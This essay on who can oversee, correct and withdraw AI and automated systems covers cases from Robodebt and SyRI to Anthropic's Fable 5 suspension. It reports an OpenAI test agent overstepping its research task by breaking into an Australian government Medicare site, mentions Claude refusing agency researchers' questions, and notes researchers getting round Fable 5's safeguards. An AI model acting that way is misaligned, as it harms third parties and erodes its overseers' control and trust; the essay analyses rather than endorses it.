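The people in charge can easily turn the check off. According to Anthropic, a user can change modes with a keystroke, and an administrator can set an organisation's default or disable auto mode. Users can also run Claude Code with neither human approval nor the automated check, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Auto mode adds oversight for those users, but it may reduce oversight for people who had been reading every request carefully. Anthropic still recommends that they personally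 review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Most people keep the default they are given, so the company that chooses it has a lot of influence. In February, Claude Code asked for approval by default. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Competition may have encouraged the change, but better technology did not make it inevitable. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Anthropic could have kept the old default and offered auto mode to anyone who wanted it, as it had done until August.

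### When the overseer is outside the company

A government can't approve, watch or interrupt an agent it doesn't know about. On 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing internally broke into a website where the Australian government publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The agent retrieved public and non-public files, though OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Someone who checked only the agent's answers about spending might have seen nothing wrong.

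Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. By 12 August, OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident during a review of billions of past agent runs. Four weeks later, on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and didn't see the message until the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness in the website on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator didn't hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email.

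OpenAI attributed the four weeks to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some delay was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the government's time. But the company could have sent a provisional warning to a named official and then kept investigating. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, that its protocols had not been good enough. Six days after the email, OpenAI released a framework for publishing such incidents, which puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. After an earlier incident, OpenAI had said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI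 acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the government had causal power, since it could repair its website and investigate the company, but it lacked epistemic access for almost twelve weeks. It did not have to depend entirely on OpenAI, because the break-in happened on its own server and better monitoring might have revealed it in June. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had failed to detect the break-in. But a website's owner sees only what happens on that site, while OpenAI could also see from its records what the agent had been asked to do and which other sites it had tried.

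## Who can withdraw a deployed AI system, and how long it takes

Once Services Australia knew about the break-in, it could repair its own website but not switch off the agent, which ran on OpenAI's computers. Only OpenAI could do that, either by choice or under orders from a court or a government with authority over the company. The power to correct a deployed system's mistakes and the power to stop the system often belong to different people.

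### Correcting, changing and withdrawing

The caseworker in the benefits office corrects one output when he releases a payment that the program would have suspended. An official changes the system when she raises the threshold from 70 to 90, and so does the supplier when it retrains the program to stop penalising irregular working hours. Withdrawal means taking the system out of use, by its owner's choice or under compulsion. If the supplier runs the program on its own computers, the powers might be divided like this:

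| | Correct one output | Change the system | Withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (the caseworker) | Yes, by overriding it | No, but he can report faults | No |
| Deploying organisation (the office) | Yes | Yes, through thresholds, procedures and staffing | Yes, in its own offices |
| Vendor (the supplier) | Seldom | Yes, through the data, the formula and the safeguards | Yes, for every customer, if its contracts allow |
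| Court | Yes, if the applicant appeals | Sometimes, by imposing conditions | Yes, if it finds the use unlawful |
| Regulator | Sometimes, after a complaint | Yes, within its legal powers | Yes, if a law gives it that power |

A legislature can do any of these things by passing a law, though usually more slowly.

Correcting an AI system's individual outputs can delay its withdrawal. If a benefits office pays every applicant who hires a lawyer, no judge ever rules on the program, and the program goes on suspending payments to people without lawyers.

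### Sixty-one cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 cases in which public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused automated systems. Only 31 of these involved systems that had been in use. Nine systems ended after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition.

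The most common reason for cancellation, in 31 of the 61 cases, was that officials or politicians doubted the system's effectiveness. Criticism or protest from civil society contributed to 26 cancellations, critical media coverage to 24 and legal action to 19. Cancellations usually had several causes, with a total of 147 across the 61 systems, or about 2.4 each. Of the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge.

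Ellul could have accepted the most common reason for withdrawing a system, since an office that drops a program for failing to find fraud is still looking for the most efficient method. The bans on facial recognition fit his theory less well, because some opponents objected to surveillance even when it worked.

This list can't be used to calculate a cancellation rate, because most governments publish no register of the systems they use and nobody knows how many could have been cancelled. Thirty-one cancellations would be 31 per cent of 100 comparable systems, but under 2 per cent of 2,000. The list is also incomplete. Redden and colleagues found their cases in 2020 by asking experts and searching public documents and news reports. These methods are unlikely to find a contract that a head of service quietly let lapse, so the list probably overstates how often journalists and protesters were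 involved. To measure a rate, researchers would need to take every system that a government installed in a given year and follow them all for, say, five years.

A newer collection has the same limitation. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had ended with an organisation abandoning the system. They chose sufficiently documented cases from different fields, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for campaigns in general.

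They found that the campaigns tended to go through six phases, though not always in order. People discover that a system exists or does harm, gather evidence, and publicise it. Then they argue with the owner, who decides whether to repair or abandon the system. If the owner abandons it, the final phase is replacing it and dealing with past harm. Publicity can make the owner decide very quickly. Oregon's human services department had been working on a pilot of a child-welfare algorithm for four years when the Associated Press published a critical story, and the department decided to stop two weeks later.

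Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice. In every case where a court or an executive agency forced the decision, the process took much longer, often several years. This doesn't prove that courts cause the delay, because people usually go to court only after an owner has refused to abandon the system.

### How long three withdrawals took

The Dutch government used SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, to combine records from different agencies and identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In 2014, before the government had approved the detailed rules, its legal advisers at the Council of State warned that the rules allowed officials to use almost any kind of personal data. A group of civil rights organisations sued in 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. On 5 February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated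 the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government did not appeal.

Dutch law lets organisations sue on behalf of a general interest, so the campaigners didn't need to find someone whom SyRI had wrongly accused. Finding such a person would have been difficult because the government kept the risk model secret, and the court counted this secrecy against the government. Johnson and colleagues write that the system falsely predicted fraud by thousands of people, but that description fits a separate scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued parents over childcare benefits.

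Australia's Robodebt was simple automation, with no machine learning. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported when claiming benefits. For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose her job and claim support for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Robodebt would divide her A$13,000 by 26 and assume she had earned A$500 every fortnight. She would appear to have hidden A$500 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, and would have to prove otherwise or repay money she didn't owe.

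Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that this kind of averaging might be unlawful, but the full scheme began in 2016. In March 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against a debt based on averaging. The department did not appeal, the decision remained unpublished, and the scheme continued. When legal aid lawyers brought a test case in 2019, the government cancelled their client's debt before a judge could rule on the method. The lawyers brought a second case for Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded in court that her debt was invalid. By then, the government had claimed at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. Relatives later told a royal commission that the debts had contributed to suicides.

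Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. City officials complained to the state from at least January 2023 that the cars were blocking traffic and emergency vehicles. The city had no power over the permits. In August, one state regulator allowed Cruise to expand its paid service. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October, another regulator, the Department of Motor Vehicles, suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon paused driverless operations in the rest of the country.

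| System | Early warning | End of use | Time between them | Who forced it | Harm before it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | 2014, from the Council of State | February 2020 | More than 5 years | Civil rights groups and a union, through a court | Intrusion into residents' private lives; number wrongly investigated unknown |
| Robodebt | Late 2014, from government lawyers | November 2019 | About 5 years | Legal aid lawyers, through test cases | At least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts |
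| Cruise in California | January 2023, from city officials | October 2023 | 9 months, or 22 days after the crash | A state regulator | Blocked emergency vehicles; one pedestrian severely injured |

These times depend on what counts as a warning. If we count from the first widespread public criticism of Robodebt, around the end of 2016, the scheme lasted three more years instead of five. Cruise's cars were still withdrawn much faster, partly because they needed a permit that the regulator could suspend, whereas Robodebt could continue until somebody proved it unlawful. The harm was also easier to see, since Cruise's cars recorded the accident on video, while a Robodebt letter looked much like any other demand for money. Cruise's passengers could take a taxi with a driver, so the suspension disrupted little. But the case also shows how much can depend on one shocking event, because months of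 complaints about blocked streets had achieved far less.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Governments can act even faster when one company runs a system on its own computers. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites reports that the company had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

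The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or pull the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government never published its evidence.

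The withdrawal ended after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and public access returned on 1 July. Under the terms described by the Atlantic Council, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

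The order's legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department used a letter that tells a particular company it needs a licence to export something, and Rozenshtein notes that nobody had previously enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether access is an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. One company sued over the order on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. A government can therefore get what it wants in practice before a court has considered whether its order is legal.

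The order also influenced other companies. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a voluntary framework for government review of new models has become voluntary in name only. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not released the framework by October, so the public could not tell which models it covered. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes a bill that would create an explicit power to make developers slow or shut down their models after a catastrophic incident.

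The case shows that a government can withdraw a hosted model worldwide in an evening. It is much weaker evidence of whether people could manage without a system they depend on, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. In terms of Collingridge's dilemma, the government acted while the model was new and easy to control, but before the government could show publicly that there was much to fear.

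### Models that nobody can recall

The June order worked because only Anthropic and a few cloud companies could serve the models. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model without the developer's help. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall such a model once released, and that users can remove its safeguards by training it further. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) agrees that developers lose control when they publish weights, but thinks export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

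Suppose 5,000 organisations have downloaded a model, and a regulator orders all of them to delete it. Even if 99 per cent obey, 50 copies remain, and anyone who has one can make more, so the order reduces the number of users without reversing the release. Withdrawing a hosted model also achieves little if people can already download another with the same dangerous ability. Anthropic says Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that could match Fable 5's demonstration. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has published the weights of other Kimi models.

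This matters less in the benefits office. If the office runs a downloaded model, a court can order it to stop, and once the office complies, the applicant is as well protected as by a recall. Downloaded copies are a problem mainly when a regulator can't identify or reach the users. Suppliers can't recall these copies for safety reasons, but neither they nor a foreign government can arbitrarily switch off the office's program overnight.

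### Giving up a system people rely on

The US defence department had relied on Claude for much longer than anyone had relied on Fable 5. *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the department used Claude widely on classified and unclassified networks. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted unrestricted access. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to PBS, most agencies had to stop at once, but the defence department got six months to phase out the technology already embedded in military platforms. *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also labelled Anthropic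 a supply-chain risk.

The six-month period is a rough sign of how much the military depended on Claude. If it could have replaced Claude in a week, it would have had little reason to keep using a supplier its own leaders called a security risk. However, the period shows only how long the president was willing to allow. He may have wanted time to bargain, and replacing Claude might have taken more or less than six months. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the department's deadline for ending all activities involving Anthropic was 30 September, seven months after the announcement.

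Anthropic challenged its supply-chain designations, which were made under two laws, in two courts. In August a California court struck down the designation under the first law and found that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in September an appeals court upheld the ban on Anthropic in military contracts. That decision concerned the second law, which the court read as requiring no hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found it reasonable for the Department of War to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. The government had evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency.

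The dispute was therefore partly about the vendor's power as an overseer. Anthropic had tried to restrict how its customer used the system, and the customer decided it could not depend on a supplier with that power. Anthropic was still contesting the ruling in November, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that government contractors who relied on Anthropic's models faced legal risk and disruption.

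The department was giving up one supplier but continuing to use AI. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI on classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic. This supports the view that organisations can replace a language model more easily than they can return to working without one. The dispute tests only how hard it is to replace a model, which still took months.

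Consumers can also become attached to a model, as many ChatGPT users did to GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it in August 2025 without a transition period. GPT-5 was a working fallback by most technical measures, but some users complained that the change had disrupted their workflows, and others that they had lost a companion. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back.

In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, which is several hundred thousand people for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Many protested again, but this time the company went ahead. People had had a chance to move to newer models in the intervening six months, although OpenAI had encouraged them to move by making those models the default.

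ChatGPT's subscribers had no right to keep the model, but they had influence because they could cancel their subscriptions. The applicant in the benefits office has neither a right over the system nor that influence. She can't go to another provider, and she may not know that a program scored her. Johnson and colleagues similarly found that owners abandoned consumer products faster than systems that organisations used on people who often didn't know about them.

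### What makes withdrawal easier

In August 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, withdrew a grading algorithm four days after students received their results. The pandemic had prevented students from sitting their A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, so Ofqual used a statistical formula to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. The formula lowered almost 40 per cent of them. Students protested over the weekend, and on Monday the government agreed to use the teachers' grades wherever these were higher.

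Several unusual conditions made this possible. The teachers' grades already existed, so nobody had to build a replacement. Hundreds of thousands of families learned the results on the same morning, and many students could compare their grade with what their teachers had expected. These families lived in every constituency in England, so members of parliament had a reason to listen. Robodebt's victims, by contrast, received their letters separately over several years, and many assumed the mistake was their own.

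Where no fallback exists, even a successful legal challenge can create new problems. Johnson and colleagues describe how officials scrambled to train human assessors after courts ruled against algorithms that allocated care. If a court ordered the benefits office to stop using its program at once, the ten remaining caseworkers could decide only 120 of the 600 daily claims. If the office could add ten trained caseworkers at the end of each month, it would take four months to get back to the 50 it needs, and by then 24,000 claims would be waiting. The court could avoid the backlog by letting the office keep using the program for those four months, but honest applicants would go on losing their payments. The court could reduce both harms by immediately banning automatic suspensions while allowing the office to use the program for other work.

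Opponents also need evidence, and they can gather it before a system does any harm if the government announces its plans. When Missouri published a proposed algorithm for allocating home care, legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to estimate its effects on 1,200 patients. But Pittsburgh experimented with a predictive policing program for over a year before the public learned of it, so nobody outside the government could have challenged it during that time, even with a legal right to do so.

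Legal action costs far more than most individuals can afford. Johnson and colleagues report that lawyers for people receiving home care in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent over $40,000 on expert advice to win a settlement. At £200 an hour, 2,000 hours would cost £400,000. It would make no sense for one applicant to spend that much over two months of rent support worth £1,500, but about 270 such applicants together have £400,000 at stake. Unions, legal aid organisations and group lawsuits add publicity, and without them a harmful system may never come before a judge.

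A vendor can keep selling a system after one customer has withdrawn it. In 2020, the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would happen. Its maker renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and another firm later acquired some of its technology. Unless a regulator acts against the vendor, each city may have to repeat the campaign to withdraw the system.

Most owners also leave past decisions in place. As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, Oregon did not reopen child-welfare investigations it had closed with its algorithm's help. Idaho's settlement, by contrast, guaranteed that people whose budgets the algorithm had cut would keep receiving the original amount. If the benefits office switched off its program, the woman who scored 82 would still be without her rent money until somebody reopened her file.
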